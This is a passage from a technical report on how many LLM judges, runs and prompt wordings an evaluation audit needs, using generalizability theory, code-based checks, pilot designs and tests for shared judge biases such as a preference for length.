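Each judge ran five times at temperature 1. For the commercial models, the share of requirements whose label changed at least once ranged from 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 14.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning. Turning on reasoning raised Haiku's share to 14.1% but slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's. These figures are not comparable with Shergadwala's, which come from runs at temperature 0.

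The researchers also changed the layout of the judge's prompt at temperature zero, such as by listing the requirements in a different order. In six of the nine commercial setups, this changed more labels than a second run at temperature 1 did. For Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, a new layout changed 6.2% of labels, compared with 2.5% for a second run.

The main figures combine all eight instruction types, some of which have little data. Only 25 requirements concern specific words or symbols, and if they were satisfied at the overall rate of about 85%, only about four would be failures or partial failures. Accuracy is also a weak test because most requirements were satisfied. A program that always answered "satisfied" would be right 85.0% of the time, and only three of the 11 setups did better.

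### How many judges different constructs need

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), a finance study, comes closer to the table an auditor would want. It had seven models from different companies score 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. An earnings call is a company's question-and-answer session with analysts. The management answers averaged about 3,900 words. Each model scored each call once on each measure, at temperature zero with the same prompt.

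They divided the variance of each measure into a part for the text, a part for how high or low each model scores overall, and a remainder that combines run noise with disagreement about particular texts. The text accounted for 34% of the variance on average, but 74% for sentiment and only 4% for a "specificity ratio". The last two columns below, calculated from their published estimates with the D-study formulas, show how many models must be averaged, with one run each, to reach a coefficient of 0.80.

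| Measure | Text | Model | Remainder | Models for Eρ² = 0.80 | Models for Φ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74.0% | 9.9% | 16.1% | 1 | 2 |
| Innovation | 52.0% | 24.6% | 23.4% | 2 | 4 |
| Climate risk | 58.5% | 10.1% | 31.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Uncertainty | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.9% | 4 | 16 |
| Management clarity | 25.5% | 29.1% | 45.4% | 8 | 12 |
| Integrity | 12.8% | 58.8% | 28.4% | 9 | 28 |
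| Specificity ratio | 3.9% | 68.3% | 27.9% | 29 | about 100 |

The number of judges needed can differ widely between constructs, even with the same pool of judges and the same texts. It also depends on how the scores will be used. Four models are enough to rank calls by uncertainty, but comparing each score with a fixed cut-off would take 16, because some models give much higher scores than others.

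The table can't show how many runs each measure needs, because each model scored each call only once. Its figures also depend on the assumption that further models would resemble these seven, which is doubtful for the bottom row.

The specificity ratio showed the least agreement. This is the most surprising result, because the ratio has the clearest rule and Boustanifar and Mansouri expected it to show the most agreement. The model counts names, dates, amounts of money and other specific items, then divides by the total number of words. The median number of items ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The models' word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. According to its output, DeepSeek's model estimated the number of words by dividing the number of characters by 4.5.

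Newer models did better when the researchers rescored 250 of the calls in September 2026, using models from OpenAI and Google. The correlation between the two companies' ratios rose from 0.37 to 0.61. The models' word counts were still inaccurate, ranging from about half the true number to the true number.

The justifications in this study varied between models even when the scores agreed. Conversely, for one call by the retailer Best Buy, two models cited the same remarks about tariffs, but one gave a political-risk score of 0.75 and the other 0.00. Pairs of models agreed less on scores that both rated as confident than on other scores.

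### Categories within one type

A broad category such as "subjective" may still be too coarse. In *Hidden Measurement Error*, the run variance of safe-or-unsafe verdicts ranged from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes, which means that two runs disagreed on 0.2% of verdicts in the first category and 6.6% in the second. Each category had only about 12 responses on average, so one or two borderline responses could account for much of the difference.

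Dalerci and colleagues found a smaller range across ten runs of one judge, with 200 outputs per task. The 95% interval for the average score was 0.009 wide for factual correctness and 0.021 wide for noise sensitivity (errors caused by irrelevant material).

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares criteria using item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. On TopicalChat, a set of conversations, the judges' reliability was 0.34 to 0.53 for understandability and 0.70 to 0.87 for naturalness, coherence and engagingness. On HelpSteer-2, a set of rated assistant replies, their reliability for coherence was only 0.40 to 0.68. Criteria with the same name can evidently differ in reliability, so an auditor shouldn't reuse another study's number of runs just because that study also measured "tone".

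No published G-study appears to have crossed runs, judges and instruction types. Kishore crosses runs, models and prompts, but with simulated ratings of a single writing task. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* comes closest with real data. It has separate estimates for two types of task, and the LLM raters were more consistent on stories than on emails. But stories and emails here are types of essay written by 30 students, and the design has no facet for runs.

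### Checking countable rules with code

For a word limit, the number of runs an auditor needs is usually zero. Shergadwala recommends using code for anything a program can verify and keeping LLM judges for tone, reading comprehension and difficult grammar. The 200-word limit for performance reviews takes a few lines of Python:

```python
review = json.loads(output)
text = review["strengths_summary"] + " " + review["growth_areas_summary"]
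passes = len(text.split()) <= 200
```

The first line also checks the format, because it raises an error if the output isn't valid JSON. This check gives the same result on every run and takes almost no compute, so the auditor can run it on every output instead of a sample.

By this standard, 13 of Shergadwala's 16 objective questions didn't need a judge. The other three are about active voice, future tense and the verb in the headline. Checking the 13 with code would have removed every unstable verdict among the objective questions for the performance review and about 70% of those for the career statement. The unstable career-goal check, for example, needs only a simple text search.

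Boustanifar and Mansouri directly tested splitting a task this way. When they kept each model's count of specific items but divided it by the true number of words, the average correlation between the models' ratios rose from 0.23 to 0.47. The remaining disagreement was over which items were specific, and a program would need its own language model to decide that.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses a similar split for a whole benchmark. Code checks the formatting, vocabulary and syntax rules, and GPT-4o-mini scores the semantic and legal ones. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with two human annotators was 0.82 and 0.83. An auditor who splits instructions this way should report the code results and the judge's scores separately, because only the judge's scores need a D-study.

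A fixed checker also makes it easier to study how models apply an instruction. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) used code to check three rules: an exact word count, a keyword used exactly once, and a length of 8 to 12 words. Rewording the instruction changed how often models complied, even when the required count stayed the same. With an LLM judge, some of that change could have been judging error.

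Code has no run variance, but it can still apply the wrong rule. The Python above counts "well-being" as one word and also counts a dash with spaces around it as a word. An exact text search would fail a summary that quotes a project correctly except for a capital letter. The auditor should settle these cases with the client, then read the outputs that fail and a few that come close. For a 200-word limit, that means reading every output between about 195 and 205 words.

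## How precise the calculated number of runs is

In the D-study, the invented audit needed five runs of one judge to rank summaries on the word limit, and four judges with one run each to compare tone scores with a cut-off. Both calculations use the pilot's variance components as if they were exact. If the auditor had drawn 50 other summaries and four other judges, the components would have been different, and the answers might have been too.

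### Four judges are a small sample

A mean square varies less by chance when it has more degrees of freedom (df). If the effects are normally distributed, its standard deviation is √(2/df) times its expected value. That is 7% for runs, with 400 degrees of freedom, 12% for output × judge, with 147, and 82% for judges, with only three because there are four judges.

The same assumption gives a rough 95% interval. A chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared bell-curve deviations, has 95% of its values between 0.216 and 9.35 when there are three degrees of freedom. The judge mean square for tone was 15.65, so its expected value could plausibly lie anywhere from

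3 × 15.65/9.35 = 5.0 to 3 × 15.65/0.216 = 217

Subtracting 0.65 and dividing by 150, as in the original estimate of 0.10, gives an interval for σ²ⱼ from 0.03 to 1.4. With one run per judge, a Φ of 0.80 requires (σ²ⱼ + 0.25)/nⱼ to be at most 0.10, so the auditor needs three judges at the low end of the interval and 17 at the high end.

The table repeats this for each component of the tone pilot. Each row changes one component and holds the others at their estimates.

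| Component (invented) | Estimate | Degrees of freedom | Rough 95% interval | Judges needed for Φ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.40 | 49 | 0.26 to 0.65 | 3 to 6 |
| Judge | 0.10 | 3 | 0.03 to 1.4 | 3 to 17 |
| Output × judge | 0.20 | 147 | 0.16 to 0.26 | 4 to 5 |
| Run | 0.05 | 400 | 0.04 to 0.06 | 4 |

An auditor who only ranks the summaries doesn't need σ²ⱼ. Reaching an Eρ² of 0.80 then takes three judges, and uncertainty in the output component, the largest source of doubt, only changes that count to between two and four. A fixed pass mark is harder to plan for because it depends on σ²ⱼ, which the pilot estimates least precisely.

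The 147 degrees of freedom for output × judge also somewhat overstate the precision, because they assume that every judge disagrees with the others to the same extent. In real pools, one judge often disagrees more than the rest. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the 95% interval for the single-judge ceiling on MT-Bench was 0.46 to 0.72 with all nine judges, but the ceiling for the six current judges was well outside that interval. The interval accounts for chance variation in the data, but not for changes in which judges are included.

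### The number of runs for the word limit

The calculation that gives five runs for the word limit doesn't use σ²ⱼ, so its result may be more reliable. A parametric bootstrap can test this. It redraws each mean square at random, with the spread that its degrees of freedom imply, recalculates the number of runs, and repeats this thousands of times.

For the invented word-limit pilot, five runs would reach an Eρ² of 0.80 in only about 60% of the draws, ten runs in about 84% and 15 runs in about 90%. In 3% or 4% of the draws, disagreement between judges alone accounts for all the error that an Eρ² of 0.80 allows, so no number of runs is enough. The 95% interval for the number of runs needed therefore starts at two and has no finite upper limit, because it leaves out only 2.5% of the draws at the top.

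Run noise contributes very little to this uncertainty. Its interval, 0.26 to 0.35, moves the answer only between four and five runs. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number the run noise is divided by, which is a quarter of the signal (0.15) minus the disagreement (0.08). The result, 0.07, is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Repeating the pilot's calls more often would hardly help, but doubling the number of summaries to 100 would lower the upper end of the interval for the number of runs to roughly 20.

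Using several judges is also safer here. Four judges with one run each would meet the same target in about 96% of the draws and would need four calls per summary instead of 15.

### Intervals in published studies

Kishore reports intervals for all the variance components in the simulated ratings. There are 7,200 ratings but only three models, and the variance in the models' strictness is 0.077, with an interval of 0.020 to 4.136. The run variance is 0.108, with a much narrower interval of 0.104 to 0.112. For the design with four wordings and three models, Kishore projects a Φ of 0.90, but putting the two ends of the strictness interval into the same formula gives 0.43 and 0.92. The projected Eρ² of 0.93 doesn't change, because it leaves out strictness.

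Using only three prompt wordings causes the same problem, which is why the estimates of Φ in Zhu's 200 simulated studies ranged from 0.667 at the 5th percentile to 0.988 at the 95th. The estimated variance component for wording averaged 0.177, close to the true 0.175, but its standard deviation across studies was 0.183. This is about what the √(2/df) rule predicts, since two degrees of freedom give a standard deviation as large as the component itself. An auditor who wanted a Φ of 0.90 would average over five wordings if the study gave the low estimate, but use only one if it gave the high estimate.

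*The Dice Roll Method* shows how much the calculated number of runs can depend on the comparison. It uses no judges, and the score is the number of brands a model names in an answer (on a log scale). Each run is another answer to the same question. Both rows below are for Google's Gemini and a target of 0.80.

| Questions | Variance between questions | Variance between runs | Runs needed | 95% interval |
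|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 different questions | 0.378 | 0.069 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Five versions of one gift question | 0.006 | 0.082 | 56 | 19 to no finite number |

The run noise is nearly the same in both rows. The calculated 56 runs come from the tiny variance between the five versions, which was zero in 35% of the bootstrap draws. The 56 is not a recommendation, because the data are compatible with the five versions not differing at all, in which case more runs would have no difference to measure.

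The paper's first version recommended 5 to 7 runs for exploratory work, 10 to 12 for confirmatory work and 15 to 20 for rigorous work. The corrected version withdraws these numbers because the reliability figures behind them came from synthetic data that the analysis code had loaded instead of the real answers. It instead recommends doing a pilot of about ten runs and using the results to calculate how many runs are needed.

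That rule held up well on data from three outside groups. The paper estimated the components from the first ten runs and predicted the reliability of averages over other numbers of runs. In 37 of 39 cases the prediction was within 0.05, the margin set in the preregistered plan, and the other two were partial successes. In one data set, ChatGPT answered the same political questionnaire 100 times, and the prediction from ten rounds was within 0.04 of the reliability of a 50-round average. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works for runs of a language model. But the paper tested predictions only for more runs, which is the facet pilots already measure best, and not for new judges or wordings.

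A large data set can still give an imprecise generalizability coefficient. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) collected 60,112 scored evaluations of six models on four safety benchmarks. It tested the models both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model and may split its task into steps or pass it between several calls. The reliability analysis examined whether one overall safety score would rank the models in the same order with other scaffolds and benchmarks. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

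The interval is so wide because the models are the object of measurement and there were only five of them, after Gringras dropped one that lacked a benchmark. The bootstrap resampled the five with replacement, so a typical draw contained only three or four different models. The estimate also varied a lot under reasonable changes to the analysis. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could keep the sixth model, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions, and every interval included zero. A D-study projected 0.51 for eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, but that figure was calculated from the same uncertain variance components. Gringras concludes that a single composite score shouldn't decide whether to deploy a model. That seems right, although five models are too few to show whether the composite is reliable.

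### Ranking the remedies

The D-study is still useful, because an auditor often needs to know only what to spend the next dollar on. In simulations under the default model in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, the D-study identified the best next investment every time. The paper also found that a small pilot gave the same qualitative guidance as a run eight times larger, and it recommends using the results as a diagnostic rather than a mechanical rule.

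Ranking the remedies is easier than calculating the number of runs needed. Some of the ranking requires no estimates. For example, adding judges is better than adding runs when judges are random and all calls cost the same. The signal, σ²ₒ, also appears in the coefficient for every design, so an error in it raises or lowers all the coefficients without changing their order. The number of runs, however, depends on the size of σ²ₒ and is then rounded up to a whole number.

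Where the order depends on the estimates, the components often differ by more than their uncertainty. For tone, the interval for disagreement is 0.16 to 0.26 and the interval for run noise is 0.04 to 0.06, so the auditor can be fairly confident that disagreement is larger. When repeat calls are cheap, the best number of runs per judge varies less with the estimates than the total number of runs does. For the word limit, with repeats at a tenth of the price, the best number was 5.8, and it varies only from 4.6 to 7.7 across the interval for disagreement because the formula takes a square root.

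One run per judge was always best in the budget calculations from *Ask Which, Not How Good*, but the best number of judges ranged from four to 18.

The ranking of which changes would help most can still shift when the statistical model or the starting design changes. For the AILuminate safety verdicts, the April 2026 version of *Hidden Measurement Error* found that doubling the number of responses would help most, while the latest version ranks averaging over several judges first. The earlier version had refitted the data with each of its three judges left out in turn, and judges' disagreement about particular responses stayed among the two largest components, at 33% to 45% of the variance. This suggests that the result didn't depend heavily on which judges were included, but the check couldn't test whether the choice of what to calculate affected the ranking.

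### The minimum detectable difference

An auditor can avoid part of the problem by planning for the smallest difference the scores can detect instead of a coefficient. The formula for this minimum detectable difference, 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ)), leaves out the signal, which in many studies is the component estimated from the least data. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the interval for the minimum detectable difference was roughly ±7% of the estimate, while the interval for the variance between systems was more than 100%. On MT-Bench, with 30 questions and one judge, the minimum detectable difference was 0.63 points, with an interval of 0.60 to 0.66.

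The paper attributes this precision to error components with tens of thousands of degrees of freedom. That figure is too high when a single judge is used, because the largest source of error on MT-Bench is then disagreement between judges about the systems. With 42 systems and nine judges, that component has 41 × 8 = 328 degrees of freedom, which is still far more than the 41 for the systems.

In the invented tone pilot, three judges with one run each can detect a difference of 0.80 points, with a rough interval of 0.73 to 0.89. The coefficient for the same design is 0.83, but it could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.89 from uncertainty in the signal alone, so the auditor can't be sure that the design meets a target of 0.80. To detect a difference of a full point between two summaries, the auditor would calculate that two judges are enough, or three at most after allowing for the interval.

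This works for comparing summaries with one another. To compare a summary with a fixed pass mark, the auditor needs the absolute error, which includes σ²ⱼ, which is estimated with three degrees of freedom.

### A pilot procedure

The pilot should use only two runs per judge and put the remaining calls toward more judges, because two runs are enough to separate run noise from disagreement between judges. The table compares three pilots for tone instructions, each with 600 calls, assuming that all three produce the same estimates.

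| Summaries × judges × runs (invented) | Rough 95% interval for σ²ⱼ | Judges needed for Φ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 4 × 3 | 0.03 to 1.4 | 3 to 17 |
| 50 × 6 × 2 | 0.04 to 0.62 | 3 to 9 |
| 25 × 12 × 2 | 0.05 to 0.31 | 3 to 6 |

Twelve judges give the narrowest interval, but an auditor may struggle to find 12 worth using, and 25 summaries leave the signal less certain. Six judges look like a sensible compromise if the auditor would accept all six in the real audit. Wordings are much easier to add than judges, and Kishore suggests using six to ten checked paraphrases if the result should hold for other wordings.

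Next, the auditor should put an interval on the number of judges or runs, as well as on the variance components. A bootstrap for this has to resample the judges as well as the questions. Resampling only the questions, which *Ask Which, Not How Good* describes as what a careful author does today, gave margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points, while the minimum detectable difference for one judge was 0.58 to 1.24 points. With four or six judges, redrawing the mean squares is probably better than resampling the judges, because many resamples would contain the same judge two or three times. The auditor can then choose the cheapest design that meets the target in, say, 90% of the draws.

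Bayesian estimation is the main alternative, and Kishore recommends considering it when a facet has few levels. The auditor first states which values of a component are plausible, and the data then narrow that range. This can help a lot in estimating how much judges differ in strictness. A σ²ⱼ of 1.4 would mean that judges' averages have a standard deviation of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, which is hard to believe of capable models. If the auditor had good reason to rule out a standard deviation above 0.6 points, σ²ⱼ could be at most 0.36 and seven judges would be enough. With only four judges in the pilot, though, the result would depend heavily on that assumption, so the auditor should report it and base it on other audits where possible.

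If the interval still includes impractically large counts, the auditor can treat the judges as fixed and limit the claim to that panel, or drop the pass mark and report a ranking.

The chosen design also needs to be checked on new outputs. If the auditor chooses three judges for tone, two separate panels of three can each score the same fresh batch of summaries once. The correlation between the panels' averages should be close to the projected Eρ² of 0.83. With 50 summaries, it could fall anywhere between about 0.72 and 0.90 by chance, so 200 would make a better test. Ideally, one panel would use judges that were not in the pilot. A correlation far below the projection could mean that the new judges disagree more, or that the new summaries differ less.

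The auditor should log the version of every judge and keep the raw replies. Comparing early scores with late ones may reveal a change, but the result can depend on the test used. In *The Dice Roll Method*, a regression test flagged 142 of 180 sets of repeated answers to politically neutral questions, while a test that compared the whole distribution of early and late answers flagged none. The paper now recommends shuffling the early and late labels many times, checking whether the real difference is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones, and ignoring differences too small to matter.

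When one judge changes, the auditor can rerun only that judge instead of repeating the whole pilot. In the design with six judges, the new version can score the same 50 summaries twice, which takes 100 calls per instruction type, and the auditor can then refit the model with the new scores in place of the old ones. After a major update to the application, the auditor also needs new summaries, because the old ones no longer show how much the application's outputs differ.

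## Consistent judges that are wrong

A G-study measures only how scores differ between judges and between runs. If every judge makes the same mistake on every run, the calculation treats that mistake as a real difference between summaries.

### How a shared error becomes signal

The universe score contains any error that all the acceptable judges, wordings and runs share. If the error is the same for every summary, such as half a point too much for tone, it goes into the overall average and leaves the variance components unchanged. If it varies from summary to summary, it becomes part of the output component:

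σ²ₒ = variance of true quality + variance of shared error + 2 × their covariance

Suppose all the judges in the invented tone pilot prefer longer summaries, although longer summaries are no more constructive than short ones. Suppose this preference accounts for 0.10 of the 0.40 output variance. The table compares these judges with unbiased ones that have the same disagreement and run noise.

| Judges, one run each (invented) | Eρ², unbiased | Eρ², length preference | Correlation with true tone, unbiased | Correlation with true tone, length preference |
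|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

With three judges, the preference lifts the coefficient past the target of 0.80 and makes the scores less accurate. Adding judges still helps, because it averages out the errors they don't share, but the correlation with true tone can't go above 0.87. (A shared error can also lower the coefficient. If longer summaries really had a worse tone, the covariance would be negative.)

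### A length preference that agreement missed

Kishore built a preference of this kind into the simulated ratings of 120 deadline-extension requests written by learners of English. The LLM judges give longer requests extra credit, but the three simulated human raters do not. Kishore averaged the judges' scores over four wordings and three models, with one run each, and compared the result with the human scores.

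| Comparison with the human raters (simulated) | Result | Usual benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the raters' average | 0.88 | at least 0.70 |
| Weighted kappa with a single rater | 0.72 | at least 0.70 |
| Difference in average score, in standard deviations | 0.01 | at most 0.15 |

The panel passed every test. It agreed with individual raters better than the raters agreed with one another (kappa of about 0.63). The last row means little, because Kishore had shifted the judges' scores to match the human average.

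The preference appeared only when Kishore subtracted the average human score from the panel's score for each request and regressed the difference on length. For each additional 9.5 words (one standard deviation), the panel's score rose 0.23 points more than the human score (95% interval 0.15 to 0.32). So if people gave a 22-word request and a 41-word request the same score, the panel would score the longer one almost half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 5.

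Agreement is a weak test here because the better requests tended to be longer. Length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the panel's. A panel that scores longer requests slightly too high therefore still puts the requests in nearly the right order. Correcting the 0.88 for the unreliability of both sets of scores gives about 0.98, which looks almost perfect.

The overlap between length and quality also explains most of the extra signal. The universe-score variance was 0.871 for the human raters and 1.089 for the judges. In the formula above, the length preference adds 0.23², or 0.05, and the covariance term adds about 2 × 0.23 × 0.38, or 0.17. Together they raise the human variance to about 1.10, close to the judges' variance. With the human variance as the signal, the Eρ² of a single call would be 0.69 instead of 0.74.

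Kishore points out a weakness in the regression. If the judges simply spread their scores more widely than people do, the difference between judge and human scores will correlate with anything related to quality, including length. Here, the wider spread could account for less than 0.05 of the 0.23. Kishore suggests including the human average in the regression as a safeguard.

### Repeatability and bias in real judges

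*Reliability without Validity* compared 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgments at temperature zero. One benchmark, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs of answers with labels for which answer is objectively correct. There, Qwen 3 8B was slightly more repeatable than Claude Opus 4.6, with test-retest coefficients of 0.979 and 0.974, so an auditor who only reran the two judges would have slightly preferred Qwen. But Qwen picked the correct answer 64.5% of the time, and Opus did so 95.6% of the time.

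The evidence on length is more reassuring than Kishore's simulation. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in answer length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. The result covers one prompt for choosing between two answers, so it may not hold for scores. It also has no human baseline, so a correlation of zero could hide a bias against length if the longer answers were usually better.

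Padding avoids that problem because it changes the length without changing the content. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* used a fixed, harmless string as padding on LLMBar. The measured length bias was 0.55 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, so the stronger judges were less biased but not neutral.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

Adding judges reduces error only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of φ. The average of k judges then has an error variance of

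φ + (1 − φ)/k

The second part shrinks as the panel grows, but the first never does. With independent errors the variance would be 1/k, so the panel is worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, MNLI, the models judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. SNLI is the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI the models choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two answers.

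| Task | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, Kohli estimates that nine judges with independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. At the measured correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of the pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those.

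Some of the pairs are ambiguous, so the judges may sometimes have shared a reasonable minority reading. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was about 0.05 higher within a family than between families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

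A D-study can't detect this loss. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives an error variance of 0.46, of which only 0.07 shrinks as judges are added. The D-study counts that 0.07 as error and the rest as signal. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that averaging over judges reduces their disagreement about as fast as the theory predicts. This is compatible with Kohli's result because disagreement doesn't include the mistakes that all the judges make.

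Repeated runs of one judge share even more of their errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the error correlation between runs on LLMBar was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Five runs were therefore equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.4 independent votes. Predictions of the majority's accuracy were typically off by 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, compared with 0.8 points when they allowed for the correlation. Juries of different models also did worse than would be expected if their votes were independent.

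### When averaging improves accuracy

Averaging still removes the errors that judges don't share, so a panel can be more accurate than a typical member. On MNLI, the nine judges in Kohli's study were right 67.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.0% for the panel. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on most tasks, but an auditor can identify that judge only by checking the judges' verdicts against correct answers.

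*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found a similar benefit on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena. Judges scored both answers in each match from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher score won. The simpler pipeline used one judge, GPT-OSS 120B, with one wording. The other averaged over judges and wordings, as the D-study recommended, giving each answer the mean of 15 scores from three judges with five wordings each.

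The paper held out a fifth of the matches for testing. On these, the averaged scores agreed with the human voter 74.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the single judge, a gain of 7.9 percentage points. The gain was largest for persuasion (11.8 points) and creative writing (9.5), and was about 5 points for coding and factual questions.

The gain is evidence that a D-study can lead to more accurate scores, but its size depends on the comparison. When the judges picked a winner directly instead of scoring each answer, averaging raised agreement by only 3.6 points, from 68.3% to 71.9%. The figures also leave out ties, including the judges' own, so the two pipelines don't cover exactly the same matches. The baseline is always GPT-OSS, so some of the improvement may have come from the other two judges being better.

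The paper's April 2026 version compares more baselines on the 50 responses about state institutions that nine people had classified. Averaging over judges and temperatures matched the human majority on 80% of the responses. Individual configurations matched it on 66% to 84%, with an average of 76.3%. Averaging beat 73% of the individual configurations, so it is a good choice for an auditor who doesn't know which one is best.

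### Checks to run beside a G-study

For objective rules, the auditor needs outputs with known answers. Code can supply these answers for anything countable. For a rule that needs a reader, such as ending in the future tense, the auditor can take compliant summaries and edit some of them to break the rule. The auditor can then use the judges' verdicts to calculate each judge's error rate and the correlation between their errors. Kohli recommends caution if a panel's effective number of independent judges is less than half its actual number, and found that the estimate of this effective number stabilized after about 200 items. Kohli's judges made many mistakes, though. A judge with a 1% error rate would make only about two mistakes in 200 items, so the auditor would need more items or harder ones.

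Each instruction type needs its own test. In *Reliability without Validity*, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges at matching human preferences on MT-Bench but 20th at finding the correct answer on JudgeBench.

For subjective instructions such as tone, people have to score a sample without seeing the judges' scores. One rater per summary is rarely enough. In Kishore's simulation, the Eρ² of the human scores was 0.69 with one rater and 0.87 with three. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* compares judges with human raters only after the judges pass a consistency check, which avoids paying people to evaluate a judge that is too noisy to use.

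The sample should include summaries on which all the judges agree. Disputed cases are useful for finding unclear instructions, but most shared mistakes are in the unanimous cases. If people read 100 randomly chosen summaries that every judge passed and find no wrong verdicts, the 95% upper limit on the error rate for such verdicts is about 3%. The auditor should also read some of the justifications, since these can be wrong or unstable even when the verdict is correct.

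Human scores can also help correct the judges. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fitted a statistical model of the gap between human and LLM ratings for six judges, and the model's output agreed better with human ratings on both of the paper's benchmarks. A simpler remedy is to tell the judges to ignore length. Kishore recommends repeating both the G-study and the human comparison after any such change.

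The last check is whether the score depends on features that shouldn't affect it. For tone, the auditor can estimate the effect of length by repeating Kishore's regression on the human-scored sample. If the scores were about as noisy as Kishore's, 50 summaries and three raters would give a 95% interval of roughly ±0.13 points, which is narrow enough to detect an effect of 0.23 points but not one of 0.10.

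A padding test takes less work because it needs no human scores. The auditor adds a neutral sentence, such as the dates of the review period, to each of the 50 summaries in the invented pilot, and three judges each score both versions once for tone. Run noise alone would give the average difference a 95% margin of about 0.05 points, so a small shared preference should be visible. The same method works for other features, such as the order of the answers in a pairwise comparison. Judges of the word limit are supposed to consider length, so for that instruction the auditor could instead turn the paragraphs into bullet points and keep every word the same.
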